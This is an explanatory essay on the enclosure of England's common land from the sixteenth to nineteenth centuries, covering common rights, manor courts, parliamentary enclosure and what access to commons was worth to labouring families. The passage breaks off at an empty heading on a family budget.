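# The enclosure of the English commons and the loss of a subsistence fallback

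## What were the commons, and who could use them?

In England a common was land that one person owned and certain others had the right to use. The owner was usually the lord of the manor, an estate with its own court that often took in a whole village. Some of his tenants and neighbours held *rights of common*, such as the right to graze a cow or to cut turf for the fire. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, estimates that common land made up perhaps half of England and Wales in 1500 and makes up around 3 per cent of England today. Most of the difference is due to enclosure, which ended shared rights and gave a single owner sole use of each piece of land. Landowners enclosed by private agreement at first, and from the eighteenth century mostly through Acts of Parliament.

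Historians have argued for more than a century about what labouring families lost through enclosure. A family that kept a cow on the common had its own milk, and one that cut turf there had its own fuel. Either gave the family something to fall back on when work was scarce or badly paid. But most commons were not open to everyone, and families without access had no such fallback to lose.

### The land of a village

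The ploughland lay in two, three or four very large fields without hedges, which is why historians speak of the open-field system. Each field was divided into blocks called furlongs, and each furlong into long, narrow strips. A farmer's strips were scattered among his neighbours'. He ploughed and sowed them himself, and the corn on them was his alone. The field became common only after the harvest, or in a year when it lay fallow (unsown, so that the soil could recover). Then everyone with grazing rights could let their animals eat the stubble and weeds on all the strips.

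Meadow was grassland, usually beside a river and liable to flood. Here too people owned separate plots, mowed them for hay, and shared the grazing afterwards. Hay fed the animals through the winter, so the hay crop limited the size of the herd.

Common pasture stayed under grass all year. It ranged from a few closely managed acres near a lowland village to a whole northern moor. The rougher heath, fen and moorland was misleadingly called *waste*. *Co-operation and conflict*, Healey's study of how manors ran their commons between 1500 and 1700, stresses that waste was never unused land. People nearby took fuel and building materials from it, and in the fens they fished and cut reeds.

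Common land varied so much by region that few generalisations hold for the whole country. Open fields were most common in a belt of fertile land running from Dorset and Hampshire through the Midlands to the Yorkshire coast. The Pennines and the Cumbrian mountains had vast wastes. Common land of any kind was rarer in the south-east and south-west.

### One year at Laxton

Laxton, in Nottinghamshire, is the only place in Europe where a whole village still farms open fields under a working manor court, according to the University of Nottingham's *Laxton Heritage*. The university's *Arable farming* describes the three-year rotation its farmers followed. A field grew wheat or rye in the first year and "spring corn" (barley, oats, peas or beans) in the second, then lay fallow in the third. In any year, one part of the ploughland was at each stage.

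The University of Nottingham's *The farming year* describes the farming calendar before the 1730s. In October and November farmers ploughed the old fallow field and sowed it with wheat. Over the winter they ploughed the field that had just grown wheat, and in March they sowed it with spring corn. The cattle and horses also came out of the barns in March. Corn now covered two-thirds of the ploughland, so the animals had to graze elsewhere. Owners tethered some of them on the *sykes*, unploughed patches within the open fields, to keep them off the crops. Sheep grazed and manured the fallow.

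Haymaking began in June and ended by custom on 1 August, when the villagers "broke" the meadows, or opened them to animals. The wheat harvest followed. When it was over, the church bell rang and everyone who held strips could drive their animals onto the stubble. The animals grazed the wheat field until 15 October and the spring-corn field from then until 23 November, when the cattle and horses went indoors. The sheep kept grazing the spring-corn field until the following October, because it was the next to lie fallow.

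All this depended on everyone following the same calendar. If a man sowed late, his corn would still be standing when his neighbours' cows arrived, and cows turned out early would eat the neighbours' crop. In 1663 the Laxton court fined a villager 1 shilling 6 pence for turning cows out early. The University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land* includes several such cases.

### The main rights, and how people came by them

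*Pasture*, the right to graze animals, was the most lucrative right and often the most restricted. *Turbary* was the right to cut turf or peat for fuel. *Estovers* comes from a French word for "necessary", according to the Foundation for Common Land's *rights of common*. It covered wood for fires, tools and small repairs, and bracken and heather for bedding. In many places people also cut furze (gorse) to burn. Wooded manors had a separate name for each use of wood: firebote for the hearth, housebote for the house, hedgebote for fences and ploughbote for the plough. Lesser rights allowed people to fish, feed pigs on fallen acorns, or dig. In 1603 the tenants of Merdon in Hampshire claimed the right to take sand, clay and chalk from anywhere on their commons.

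*Gleaning* meant gathering the grain that reapers had dropped in the stubble, once the harvest was over. Gleaners did this on other people's strips. They believed, and their neighbours often agreed, that need and long usage entitled them to it. Some villages reserved gleaning for the poor and turned away people who did not seem poor enough.

People usually held a right of common through the land or house they occupied. Anyone who held land in the open fields could graze animals in proportion to it. Shaw-Taylor gives the example of one cow for every 30 acres. Certain houses, known as common-right cottages, carried their own right, most often to graze two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, though a neighbouring cottage might have none. On those figures, one common-right cottage brought as much grazing for cows as 60 acres of ploughland, which helps to explain why farmers rented these cottages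 when they could.

In some places people also claimed rights simply because they lived there. That claim weakened after 1607, when a common-law court set a precedent against it in Gateward's Case. Local practice did not always follow the ruling. Squatters who had used a common for long enough could sometimes establish a right to it, and some manors let landless people graze an animal if they had the means to raise one.

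### Courts and stints

The manor court ran the commons. The lord's steward presided, the tenants had to attend, and a jury of tenants, ideally 12 to 16, made the rules and judged offenders. The court also appointed villagers as officers to inspect hedges, count animals and impound strays. Castlerigg and Derwentwater in Cumberland had about 22 of these posts in the later sixteenth century, including separate "lookers" for the peat mosses and for the pigs.

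Medieval manors commonly limited grazing by a rule called *levancy and couchancy* (roughly, "rising and lying down"), which let a commoner graze only as many animals in summer as his own holding could feed through the winter. The rule stopped dealers from buying stock in spring to fatten on the village's grass. It also favoured big farms, which had more hay. Over time many manors switched to a *stint*, a fixed number of animals for each holding or cottage. Healey cites a survey of 29 southern manors in 1591, in which 21 relied on stints alone and only five reported grazing without limit, all of them in forest country, where there was more land to share.

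Juries enforced these limits against their neighbours. At Laxton they fined a man 5 shillings in 1667 for keeping more sheep on the common in summer than he had maintained in winter. A 1751 list of offences in the University of Nottingham's *Transcripts for Theme 2* records a fine of 13 shillings 4 pence for Francis Nelson, whose horses had got into the corn, and a shilling for the two by-law men who had neglected their duties.

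The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that shared pasture must end in ruin, because each herdsman gains the whole benefit of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied with cases of commons that users had maintained for generations by agreeing on limits and enforcing them. According to the University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons*, Hardin later accepted that he should have written of the "unmanaged" commons. English commons were mostly managed, though Healey allows that management may have failed in some places as population grew, making enclosure easier.

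### Who was who

The lord owned the soil of the waste and often much else in the village. The large farmers, many of them tenants, worked their land with hired men and had the largest stints. A smallholder had enough strips to occupy his family but perhaps not enough to feed it, so whether the holding paid could depend on grazing. A cottager had a house and garden, with little or no field land, and worked for others at least part of the time. If the cottage carried a common right, the family could keep a cow. The landless labourer rented a dwelling without a common right and lived by wages, plus whatever gleaning and gathering the neighbours tolerated. Village craftsmen and traders were scattered across the lower ranks. These groups were never sharply divided, and at harvest a cottager did the same work as a labourer for the same wages.

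Jurors were established tenants, possibly with some bias towards the larger ones, and the people whose access they restricted were often poorer than they were. In 1542 Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire ordered that cottagers keep no more than two cattle, a mare and a calf. In the same decade Millom in Cumberland barred lodgers and squatters from grazing any animals. At Bausley, on the Welsh border, the court ruled in 1670 that no inhabitant without a right of common could put animals on the commons. It also excluded animals from elsewhere, because well-off farmers sometimes bought up rights in a manor just to exploit its grass. Laxton, unusually, reserved its two small commons for the poor tenants of particular cottages who had no land in the fields.

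The University of Oxford case study says that what landless people could do on the commons varied by county and century, from everything to practically nothing. Its earlier description of the commons before enclosure as land where "anybody" could grow food and graze cattle is therefore too general. Healey thinks that between 1500 and 1700, most people in places that still had commons probably had some sort of access, though the valuable grazing may have been confined to far fewer. Shaw-Taylor finds that in the late eighteenth century most farm labourers had no common rights at all. Both can be right, because they concern different periods and because a person might regularly gather sticks on a common without having any right to graze a cow there.

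### Legal right and customary use

A legal right was one that a court would uphold against the owner of the land. Customary use was what people did because they always had and nobody stopped them. The word "custom" can refer to either, because a manor's long-standing customs could have legal force, and commoners went to the royal courts to defend them.

Powerful people also made customary use of land. In 1681 a group of Laxton men signed a statement about Augustin Hinde of the neighbouring hamlet of Moorhouse. They said Hinde and his son had grazed one of Laxton's fields for nine or ten years without any right to it, "because he was an emminent mann and we could not dispute it with him".

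Gleaning shows how the distinction could hurt the poor. Many labouring families relied on the grain they gleaned, and many people assumed that the law protected them in taking it. Then James Steel, a farmer at Timworth in Suffolk, sued a couple named Houghton, and in 1788 the Court of Common Pleas ruled that "no person has, at common law, a right to glean in the harvest field". *Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in Late Eighteenth-Century England* (King, 1992) traces the case and its origins. One judge sided with the gleaners, and a local newspaper reported that Steel had wanted only to keep them off his barley. But the judgment applied to all gleaning, and legal handbooks repeated it into the twentieth century. History Today's *Custom, Crime and Conflict in the English Woodland* describes how landowners in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries also used new statutes to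 treat taking dead wood for fuel as a crime, although many manors had recorded it as a custom belonging to tenants and to the poor.

The difference between owning common rights and merely using the common mattered most at enclosure. Under an Act of Parliament, owners received land in exchange for their rights, but people who had used the common without owning rights had none to exchange.

### Fallback and wage dependence

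A household's *fallback* is what it can live on if it turns down the work on offer. Its *wage dependence* is how much it needs wages to live. The larger its fallback, the less it depends on wages.

Suppose a farmer offers a cottager well below the usual day wage in May. The cottager's family has a cow in milk on the common and a stack of dried turf to cook with. They drink some of the milk and sell butter to buy flour. They could not live like this for a year, but they can for the few weeks until June, when the farmer will need men to mow his hay. So the cottager can refuse and wait for a better offer. The labourer next door has no cow and buys his fuel. His rent is due and he will have no bread by Saturday, so he takes the low wage.

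A labourer's wife could glean in August, and the grain helped to feed the family in the autumn. Gleaning was also a fallback, but it came only once a year, and after 1788 the farmer who set the labourer's low wage could lawfully keep her out of his field.

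## How was common land enclosed between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries?

Before about 1600, the enclosures that caused the most outcry were those in which a lord evicted his tenants and put sheep on their land. In the seventeenth century, owners more often enclosed by agreement or bought out their neighbours strip by strip. After 1750, they mostly went to Parliament, which let the owners of most of a village's land override everyone else.

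### Sheep, statutes and revolts

One shepherd could manage land that many families had worked when it grew corn. To convert ploughland to pasture on a large scale, a lord had to remove the tenants whose strips lay among his own, so they lost their homes and holdings along with their grazing. Recorded prices count against the usual explanation that landlords did this to profit from wool. Bradley (1918), in *The Enclosures in England*, found that the price of wool fell in the fifteenth century and then rose more slowly than that of wheat in the sixteenth. Bradley argued instead that centuries of cropping had worn out the common fields, so owners rested them under grass and later ploughed some of them again. The evidence for worn-out soil is weaker because, as Bradley admitted, nobody had harvest records from a wide enough area to show yields falling.

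Tudor governments feared that evicted families would turn to begging and theft, and that empty villages would supply no soldiers. Between 1489 and 1597 Parliament passed "tillage acts" to prevent or punish the conversion of ploughland to pasture. It also limited flocks to 2,400 sheep in 1533 and taxed sheep in 1549. Royal commissions collected evidence on depopulated villages in 1517 and 1548. But enforcement fell to the local gentry, many of whom were enclosers themselves, and they did little. Rising corn prices after 1550 probably did more than the law to keep land under the plough. Bradley found that some owners still kept converting ploughland to pasture throughout the seventeenth century.

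In July 1549 crowds in Norfolk began pulling down hedges around Wymondham. Robert Kett, a local landowner whose own fences were among their targets, became their leader. Perhaps 16,000 people camped with him on Mousehold Heath, outside Norwich, and they captured the city. They asked the king to end new enclosures and to stop lords of manors from grazing their own animals on the commons. A lord's flock could strip a common bare even without enclosure. The Earl of Warwick's army crushed the rebels in August, and the Crown hanged Kett in December.

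The Midland Rising of 1607 was more directly about enclosure for pasture. Crowds in Northamptonshire, Warwickshire and Leicestershire tore up hedges and filled in ditches, some led by John Reynolds, who called himself Captain Pouch. At Newton in Northamptonshire, local gentry and their servants killed about 40 or 50 people. The government hanged some of the leaders, then sent a new commission to investigate the enclosers.

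### Agreement and purchase

Much enclosure happened too gradually to provoke a revolt. A farmer bought or exchanged strips until he had several side by side, then hedged them with his neighbours' consent. If one person acquired every holding in a field, the common rights over it ended because nobody else was left to claim them. This gradual process could leave a farm only partly enclosed. As late as 1838, one large farm at Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire had 72 per cent of its land in hedged fields and the rest in open strips and claims on the commons.

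Owners could enclose a whole village at once only if everyone with a legal interest agreed. Since the Statute of Merton in 1235, a lord had been able to enclose waste on his own authority, but only if he left enough pasture for the freeholders. According to the Hoover Institution, the need for unanimous agreement held enclosure back because people whose rights were hard to prove expected to lose by a division, so they refused. Villages with only a few owners could agree more easily and tended to enclose earlier. A smallholder who refused also protected the labourers who gathered fuel on the same common but had no vote.

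A man might sign an enclosure agreement and then change his mind. The common-law courts could only award damages against him, but Chancery, a royal court with wider powers, could order him to do what he had promised. Tennyson (2013), in *From Unanimity to Proportionality*, traces how Chancery came to appoint commissioners to mark out each owner's new plot, as it did in Thirveton v. Collier in 1664. In 1687 a widow tried to undo an enclosure that only her husband had agreed to. The court accepted that his consent did not bind her, but turned her down because the enclosure had made her land more valuable.

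### The move to Parliament

Parliament passed its first enclosure act in 1604, for Radipole in Dorset. For more than a century such acts were rare, and early ones often just confirmed an existing agreement. Parliament at first followed Chancery's rule that every owner must consent, then slowly relaxed it. In 1738 it passed an act for Ashendon in Buckinghamshire even though the owners of shares in one holding of less than 20 acres had not joined in. According to Legal History Blog's *Tennyson on Legal Precedents of the Parliamentary Enclosure Movement* (2010), by 1750 a bill could pass with the consent of the owners of 80 per cent of the affected property. When a bill for Staverton came before the Commons in 1751, its nineteen opponents protested that they owned a quarter of the field and had common rights over all of it.

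About 80 per cent of all parliamentary enclosure took place in two bursts, in the 1760s and 1770s and during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815. Turner (1986), in *Parliamentary Enclosures*, links both to prices. Corn was cheap in the second quarter of the eighteenth century while demand for meat and dairy produce grew, so farmers on the heavy Midland soils began switching to pasture, and they continued after corn prices recovered. During the wars corn became very expensive, and owners enclosed lighter soils to farm them more intensively and ploughed upland commons in counties like Cumberland. Parliament enclosed more than half of Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Cambridgeshire in less than a century, but very little of the Welsh borders, the south-east or the south-west.

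### How much land, and by when

The historian John Wordie published the best-known estimates in 1983. The totals below are sums of his figures for each period, as Turner reports them.

| By | Share of England enclosed (Wordie) |
|---|---|
| 1500 | about 45% |
| 1600 | about 47% |
| 1700 | about 71% |
| 1800 | about 84% |
| 1914 | about 95% |

The jump between 1600 and 1700 is doubtful. When Wordie added up the enclosure he could document or estimate, he accounted for only 75 per cent of England. He assigned the missing quarter to the seventeenth century because that century had left the fewest records. Turner objects that so much enclosure in one century would surely have drawn more comment at the time, and thinks it likelier that unrecorded enclosure went on throughout the last 500 years. He adds that totals by century don't show how suddenly Parliament acted. By his count, it enclosed 18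 per cent of England in the two bursts alone, each about 20 years long.

John Chapman, who sampled the enclosure awards, put parliamentary enclosure at between 7.25 and 7.35 million acres, somewhat more than the usual count of 6.8 million. He thought formal agreements outside Parliament might have covered another 1.8 million acres. Turner, by contrast, wrote that parliamentary enclosure far exceeded private enclosure after 1750. Chapman and Sylvia Seeliger found that of 104 open fields in Sussex in 1700, only 32 disappeared through an act. They also found agreements as common as acts in four southern counties. Turner may still be right about the Midlands, since acts were scarce in much of the south.

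These disagreements matter less for 1700 than for earlier dates. Wordie's figures leave 29 per cent of England unenclosed in 1700, and Tennyson, working largely from Chapman's figures, arrives at nearly a third. The estimates for 1600 differ much more. Wordie has more than half of England still unenclosed. Gregory Clark and Anthony Clark estimated that only about 27 per cent was common land by then, in a 2001 study of land owned by charities that is summarised in *Enclosure of the English Commons*. The two measures may not cover the same kinds of land, but if the Clarks are roughly right, much of the land that Wordie counts as enclosed in the seventeenth century was private well before then.

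### From petition to fence

A parliamentary enclosure usually began when the larger landowners sounded out their neighbours at an informal meeting. They then hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting to discuss it, and fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays before Parliament next sat. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the stages that followed.

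The promoters submitted a list of every landowner in the parish with the bill. It gave the value of each holding and whether its owner supported the enclosure, opposed it or was neutral. Parliament measured consent by the value of the land rather than the number of owners. It generally looked for consent from the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value, though no rule fixed the figure and some bills passed with less.

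Suppose a village's land is worth £1,000 a year. The lord owns £600 of it, two large farmers own £100 each, and forty smallholders and cottage owners have £5 each. The lord and the two farmers hold four-fifths of the value, so they can carry the bill even if all forty others oppose it. Labourers and tenants who own no land are not on the list of owners.

A committee of MPs then examined the bill. Most came from the county concerned or a neighbouring one, and they did not have to declare a personal interest. They checked the bill against Parliament's standing orders, which included rules on consent, and heard petitions from people who objected. The Commons usually took the committee's advice, and the bill then needed approval from the Lords and the king. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed, and in Oxfordshire and Nottinghamshire about a third did. The historian W. E. Tate, who studied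 those two counties, blamed many of the failures on breaches of the standing orders. A breach could be a lack of consent or a slip in the paperwork, so the failure rate does not measure how often objectors won.

If the bill passed, the resulting act named a surveyor and, usually, three commissioners. The surveyor mapped the land. The commissioners held meetings at which people claimed their rights, and they asked residents who had used the common and for what. Anyone who disputed a decision could appeal to the county magistrates at Quarter Sessions, or to Chancery. Finally, the commissioners issued their *award*, a legal document that gave each successful claimant a separate plot and extinguished the common rights. They had it read out in public. The new owners then had to fence or hedge their plots, often by a deadline. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, just over three years passed between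 the commissioners' first meeting in June 1782 and the award in August 1785.

### The general acts

Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, nearly all of them for particular places. It also passed several general acts. The act of 1773 dealt mainly with fields that were to stay open, though people often describe it as the law that authorised enclosure. Three-quarters of the farmers in a village, by number and by value of land, could use it to adopt a new crop rotation that bound the rest. With the commoners' consent, a lord could also lease out up to a twelfth of the waste and spend the rent on improving the remainder.

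The act of 1801 collected the clauses that appeared in almost every enclosure act, so that lawyers no longer had to rewrite them, but each enclosure still needed its own act. From 1836 the owners of open fields could enclose them without going to Parliament if two-thirds of the owners agreed, measured both by number and by the value of their holdings. The number of small owners now counted, but Parliament had already enclosed most of the open fields. The act of 1845 set up permanent Inclosure Commissioners, who could approve many enclosures without a separate act and could require some land to be set aside for the poor.

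### How a poor villager could lose

A labourer who had cut furze on the common for thirty years, as his father had, generally received nothing unless he could show the commissioners that the right belonged to his house or holding.

Families who rented their homes could also lose out, even with a good claim. The Hull History Centre notes that many cottagers who owned no property grazed animals on the common through the rent they paid. The right belonged to the cottage, so at enclosure the compensation went to its owner. He could add the new plot to a farm or let it to someone else, while his tenant lost the cow's pasture. This must have affected most cottagers at Burton Latimer in Northamptonshire. By 1803, according to the village history site burtonlatimer.info, landlords and absentees owned most of the cottages there, and only four owners lived in their own.

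Cottagers who owned their homes received land, but often too little to replace what they had lost. The cottage and house commoners of Burton Latimer had shared the grazing on 800 acres of upland pasture, called the wold, and the commissioners gave them about 73 acres of it. Arthur Young, the best-known agricultural writer of the time and for years a champion of enclosure, observed that people without a legal right who received any land seldom got more than an acre. An acre could not feed a cow, and one commissioner told him that "both cow and land are sold to the opulent farmer".

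Owners shared the cost of the lawyers, survey, commissioners and roads in proportion to their land, and also paid for their own fences. Historians who thought enclosure did small owners little harm put the cost at £2 or £3 an acre. Turner wrote in 1986 that it could reach £12 once fencing was included, while Heldring and colleagues, citing his 1984 book, put the average at £12 or more. At £12 an acre, an owner of 20 acres had to pay £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. A large landowner could mortgage his estate to raise the money, but a smallholder might have to sell his land.

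Fencing also cost more per acre for small plots, because they have more boundary for their area. A square one-acre plot needs about 278 yards of fence, while a square 100-acre plot needs about 2,780 yards, or 28 per acre. A cottager's single acre therefore cost roughly ten times as much to fence as an acre on a big farm, unless a neighbour's hedge already ran along one side.

### Barton-upon-Humber

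Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, still had nearly all its common land when its landowners applied to Parliament for the enclosures of 1793–1796 (Russell, *The Enclosures of Barton-upon-Humber 1793–1796*, 1960). The town had three huge open fields, meadows called the Ings that ran down to the Humber, a marsh, separate pastures for cows and horses, and the common wolds. Hardly any land was enclosed except the closes around the houses. The leading promoters of enclosure were William Graburn, Marmaduke Nelson Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby. The Upplebys owned the tithes, which entitled them to a tenth of what the parish's farms produced.

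Heldring and colleagues, drawing on Russell's later work, report that the commissioners rejected between 12 and 15 per cent of claims on the commons. Most claimants therefore succeeded, though the figure excludes people who made no claim because they knew they had no legal case. The rights to gather furze and cut turf ended, typically without compensation, so households that had relied on them would have had to buy their fuel or find it elsewhere.

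The Upplebys gave up their tithes in exchange for 1,161 acres, close to a fifth of the land. A tithe owner took a tenth of the produce without having paid for seed or labour, so his tithes were worth more than a tenth of the land. But Turner judged that tithe owners in general received more than their tithes had been worth. The other owners also paid to fence the Upplebys' land, so a Barton cottager with a newly awarded plot could owe money for his own fence and a share of theirs.

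The new map showed straight-edged farms in place of the open fields, new roads across the parish, and no commons. The two Graburns and the Upplebys now owned 63 per cent of the land, but they had already been large owners, so the figure does not show how much they gained.

### Protest

A landowner who opposed an enclosure could petition against it, if he could afford to pursue the matter in London. People without property were more likely to attack the fences. Wall (2026), in *Reconsidering women's role in enclosure protest*, has so far identified about 150 enclosure riots between 1710 and 1830. Some involved thousands of people, and others only a handful who broke down a fence by moonlight.

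Women took part in 20 to 25 per cent of these riots, often with their children. The standard database of English riots, however, mentions women in about 1 per cent of its more than 3,000 riots, only three of which were about enclosure. Wall attributes this to the database's reliance on newspapers, which tended to report women only when they were violent. Court records name women more often. Women also appeared more often in riots that defended the right to gather. Gathering was usually their work, so they seem to have been protecting their own contribution to the family's living.

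Even 150 riots is a small number compared with the thousands of acts that Parliament passed in the same period. But the low count is weak evidence that most villagers were content, because Wall's search is unfinished, and newspapers and courts might never have recorded a broken fence that nobody prosecuted.

### Robbery or due process?

Karl Marx called parliamentary enclosure a form of robbery, in which landowners used the law to grant themselves the people's land. The historian E. P. Thompson agreed in 1963 that it was "a plain enough case of class robbery", but said that it followed rules that property owners had written. Tate, who studied the enclosure records for years, admired the commissioners and thought they had "almost an excessive regard for legality". The historian G. E. Mingay also stressed how closely they had followed the law. Most historians now accept that there was little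 corruption, according to Heldring and colleagues.

That refutes the charge that commissioners cheated, but Thompson never made that charge. He objected to the rules, which protected a right attached to a cottage and ignored a lifetime of gathering fuel. A defender of Parliament could reply that the judges in Gateward's Case had already drawn this distinction. But after that ruling, people without rights could still use the common as long as it stayed open and their neighbours let them. Once the commissioners divided the land, the distinction determined who was compensated for losing the common.

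The defence is weaker on consent, where Parliament did change the rules. Under the older practice, a smallholder with a sound legal title could stop the enclosure of his whole village by refusing to sign. By 1750 he could refuse and still lose his common rights, receive a plot he had not asked for, and owe a share of the costs.

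## What was access to the commons worth to a labouring family?

Around 1790 a farm labourer in a low-wage county earned about £18 a year. If his family kept a cow on the common, cut its own turf and gleaned after the harvest, it was perhaps £5 a year better off. Nearly half of that came from the cow, and many labourers had no right to graze one.

### Putting a price on a right

In 1990 most economic historians thought that common rights had meant little to working people by the eighteenth century. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, tested that view by estimating what the rights were worth in money. Humphries valued a right by its rent where people hired it out, by the price of what it yielded where they sold that, and by the price of something similar where they did neither. Humphries also thought that writers who sympathised with the commoners had dwelt too much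 on lost independence, and so drew attention away from lost income.

Many of the prices came from landowners' letters to the Board of Agriculture, which collected reports on farming. Some of these landowners, including Lord Winchilsea, were campaigning for cottagers to have enough land for a cow, so they had a reason to rate a cow's profits highly.

### The cow

Writers of the time often said that a cow was worth half a labourer's yearly wage. That is roughly right before costs, since her milk, calf and dung together brought in £7 to £10 a year by most estimates. Humphries put the profit after costs at between £3 and £7 around 1800, according to Yamamoto's *Staying or Leaving* (2014).

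Tan (2002), in *The Bull is Half the Herd*, argues that even this is too high. A cow gives no milk until she has calved, and the older estimates assumed a calf every year. Tan assumes two years in three. The nine estimates in the paper average £9 6s in yearly income, at 20 shillings (s) to the pound. Keeping the cow cost £3 15s (70s for winter hay and 5s for grazing). If she calved every year, the family cleared £5 11s. If she calved two years in three, average income fell by a third, to £6 4s, and the family cleared just under £2 10s, or about seven weeks' wages.

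The calving rate is the weakest number here. Tan had little evidence on small English herds of the period, so the rate is based partly on medieval farms and twentieth-century herds in Latin America, Nigeria and China. Two Cheshire farms averaged about 80 and 90 per cent in the 1750s and 1760s, but they were in cheese-making parishes and probably managed their cows better than most. At 80 per cent, the family would have cleared £3 14s.

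In any given year, a family with one cow made either more or less than the average profit. It made more than £5 in a good year, but in a year without a calf it lost nearly all of the £3 15s it had spent on the cow's keep, which was more than ten weeks' wages. A cow cost about £10, or more than half a year's wages. If one in twenty died each year, the losses would reduce the average profit by another 10s.

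Tan's figure also leaves out the work of milking and tending the cow, which helps to explain why a cottager could let his grazing right for only about 5s a year. If the grass alone had been worth £2 10s to him, farmers should have bid more for it. But a farmer had to pay someone to milk the cow, while a labourer's wife did it unpaid. Most of the profit was therefore a return on the family's work and on the £10 it had put into the cow. Without the grazing, the family might not find anyone to pay for that work.

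A family without a meadow also had to buy hay, often from the farmers who employed labourers, and some farmers were reluctant to sell. Robert Barclay told the Board of Agriculture in 1797 that these farmers were mistaken, since a labourer who relied on a farmer for hay would "keep more closely by his work". A cow could therefore make a family less dependent on wages but still leave it dependent on an employer for hay.

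### Sharing a bull

Arthur Young found cottagers who had kept their land after enclosure but given up their cows. At Baldon in Oxfordshire, many had two to four acres but no cow. Tan attributes this to their losing the use of the village bull.

A bull could serve about 20 cows in a season, so it made no sense for a family with one cow to own a bull. In many open-field villages the holder of a particular piece of land had to provide one, which ran with the common herd from May to July at no charge. Village juries enforced the duty. In 1740 one jury fined Robert Ekins 13s 4d for failing to provide a bull and a boar, and at Raunds in Northamptonshire a man got into trouble for charging for a bull he was supposed to provide free.

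These rules also stopped the bull's owner from exploiting his position. A cow that had cost a cottager £10 was useless to him without a bull, so without them the owner of the only bull nearby could have charged whatever he liked. Economists call this a hold-up problem. At Myddle in Shropshire, lists of dead villagers' goods from 1664 to 1701 record 73 cows and only two bulls.

After enclosure the cottager had to hire a bull, which Tan estimates cost about 11s. He also had to judge when his cow was in heat, which is easy to get wrong. Tan estimates that the cow's chance of calving fell from two in three in the common herd to one in two with a single hire. He puts the average profit with one hire at £1 3s, but the feed and hire costs stated in the paper imply about 13s. Matching the common herd's odds would have taken six hires, which would have wiped out the profit almost everywhere.

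Small herds survived better in some places where landlords supplied a bull cheaply. At Aston-by-Budworth in Cheshire, Sir Peter Warburton offered his tenants grazing with a bull for £1 a cow in the summer of 1749. In the following years Aston had more small herds than neighbouring Crowley, which had no such offer. But Warburton was providing grass as well as a bull, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Baldon can't separate them either, because Tan allows three acres to feed a cow and some of the cottagers there had only two. Barton Mills in Suffolk is better evidence for the theory. Owners there received 20 to 25 acres of good land and still sold their whole herds, although they may have preferred to grow corn.

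If Tan is right, the grazing was worth more to a cottager as part of a shared system than its market price suggests. A cash payment based on the 5s rent would have replaced about a tenth of the cow's average profit. Tan estimates that in the early 1800s a cottager needed the higher rent from about 6.4 acres of enclosed land to make up for giving up one cow, or from 3.4 acres if he kept her. Few cottagers received even 3.4 acres. Cash also could not buy milk where nobody sold it. The agricultural writer Nathaniel Kent complained that large farmers would not bother with small sales of milk, and that those who did sell milk and butter sent them to town.

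### Fuel

David Davies, a Berkshire clergyman who published a survey of labourers' living conditions in 1795, reckoned that a man could cut nearly a year's fuel in a week. Farmers would cart it home for him in return for the ashes. Davies put the total cost at 10s, mostly in lost wages. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) compares this with what five families at Sidlesham spent on fuel, an average of £2 8s a year. On those figures, the right to cut fuel saved a family £1 18s, or more than five weeks' wages.

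Some supporters of enclosure argued that a labourer would do better to spend the week earning wages and buy his fuel. At these prices he would have given up fuel worth £2 8s to earn 10s. He could also cut turf in slack weeks, when he had no wages to lose. But five families in one parish are a small sample, and the highest spender paid more than twice as much as the lowest.

### Gleaning

A correspondent in Shropshire told the *Annals of Agriculture*, a farming journal, that a labourer's wife could glean three or four bushels of wheat. A family ate at least half a bushel a week, so this would last six to eight weeks at most. Hammond and Hammond valued this grain at six or seven weeks' wages, but they used the correspondent's price of 13s 6d a bushel, from a time of scarcity. Wheat averaged about 5s 6d between 1780 and 1784, according to *Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in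 Late Eighteenth-Century England*. At that price the same grain was worth between two and three weeks' wages.

Sir Frederic Eden, who surveyed the poor in the 1790s, reported that several families at Rode in Northamptonshire gleaned enough wheat for a year's bread and enough beans to keep a pig, which he blamed on the village's "wretched" common-field farming. That would be at least 26 bushels of wheat. This is a single report, and the quantity is far too high to treat as typical. Yamamoto puts gleaning at 5 to 10 per cent of family income in the 1830s, a figure that appears to come from King (1991), *Customary rights and women's earnings*. That share fits the Shropshire quantity at ordinary prices.

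Mary Houghton gathered the barley at issue in the great gleaning case of 1788, *Steel against Houghton et Uxor*. In the Court of Common Pleas, Lord Loughborough ruled that a right to glean was inconsistent with property, which meant exclusive enjoyment. He also thought the custom varied too much between districts to be part of the common law. Mr Justice Gould dissented, arguing that inheritance customs also varied between districts, yet nobody doubted that there was a general law of inheritance.

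Loughborough added that gleaning hurt the poor because it cut into the farmer's profits and so into what he could pay towards poor relief. People who gleaned in the autumn, he said, might "starve in the spring". Capel Lofft, a Suffolk magistrate, argued instead that gleaning kept families off relief. Loughborough's argument is weak if the farmer would otherwise have left the grain on the ground. Martel (2023) also notes in *The Rise of Property and the Death of the Moral Economy* that four farmers paid 95 per cent of the local tax for the poor at Timworth. James Steel, who brought the case, was one of them. If his neighbours turned to the parish because they couldn't glean, he would have to pay part of the bill.

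The legal costs came to £35, nearly two years' wages for a labourer, not counting the fees of the Houghtons' own lawyers. Gleaning continued after the ruling, as the figures for the 1830s show, but only where farmers allowed it.

### Pigs, geese and wild food

Families also kept pigs and geese on some commons and gathered wild food. The value of these uses is harder to estimate because families ate much of what they raised or picked instead of selling it. Any yearly figure for a typical household would be a guess.

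People moved house to be near a good common. At Hothfield in Kent, half of the labouring poor had come from other parishes. Eden reported that the common was supposed to have drawn many of them there, because they could keep a cow or poultry on it and dig peat. Moving carried some risk, since a parish could send newcomers home if they fell into need.

### One family's budget

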